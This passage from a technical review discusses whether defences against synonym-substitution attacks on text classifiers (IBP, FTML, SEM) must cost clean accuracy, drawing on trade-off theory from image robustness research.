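The training schedule may lower clean accuracy further. IBP training gradually shifts weight from the ordinary classification loss to the worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues stopped at 80% worst-case loss, but Wang's group went to 100% to raise certified accuracy, so their network finished training without the ordinary loss.

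Smaller boxes seem to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Wang's CNN, trained with EIBC and IBP together, had a certified accuracy of 84.78% on IMDB, so its clean accuracy must be at least that high. That is above the 81.7% that Yang's group measured for a CNN trained with IBP alone, although the two groups' training set-ups differed.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Most of the theory on this question comes from work on images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

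robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but can get wrong after an allowed change. In the two-word example, the classifier that separates A and B has a natural error of 30% and a boundary error of 70%. The classifier that merges them has a natural error of 40% and no boundary error.

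For the CNN trained on IMDB, FTML raises natural error from 10.3% to 11.9% and lowers boundary error under the PWWS attack from about 89% to 7%. Both boundary figures are lower bounds, since PWWS can miss substitutions that would have changed the model's prediction.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the trade-off is unavoidable in one simple setting. They argue that robust classifiers learn to rely on different input features from ordinary classifiers, which can lower accuracy. In the two-word example, the choice between A and B helps to predict the label, but a robust classifier cannot rely on it because an attacker can change it freely.

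Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They found that, in real image datasets, images of different classes lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that either let the network's output change too quickly near each image or do not generalise well enough to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved generalisation.

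The equivalent condition for text is that no two texts with different labels can turn into the same text through allowed substitutions. Long film reviews almost certainly meet it, because two reviews of over 200 words almost never differ by only a few synonyms. Short texts may not meet it. If "cheap" is a listed synonym of both "shoddy" and "inexpensive", then "shoddy phone" and "inexpensive phone" can both become "cheap phone", so no classifier can label both originals correctly under every allowed substitution.

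In this case, the conflict comes from the synonym list, and removing the link between "shoddy" and "cheap" would resolve it. Even with the link, a classifier can label both unaltered texts correctly if the two words' vectors remain distinct, although one of the texts will then be open to attack. FTML can keep the vectors distinct, but SEM cannot if it gives both words the same code.

A network can still lose accuracy when the condition is met. The condition means only that some classifier could label all the texts in a given collection correctly under every swap. A network must also learn from limited data to classify new texts, and the choice between two synonyms may be useful evidence for classifying them. More training data might help the network find other evidence to replace what it loses.

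The largest losses are avoidable. On the IMDB CNN, FTML was more accurate than IBP on unaltered reviews and under all four attacks, although IBP also offers proofs of robustness. It is less clear whether FTML's own loss of one to three points is avoidable. A better synonym list could recover the part that comes from wrong-sense synonyms, but not the part that comes from true synonyms that favour different labels. Yang's group built synonym lists by the same rules in every experiment, so their results do not show how large each part is.
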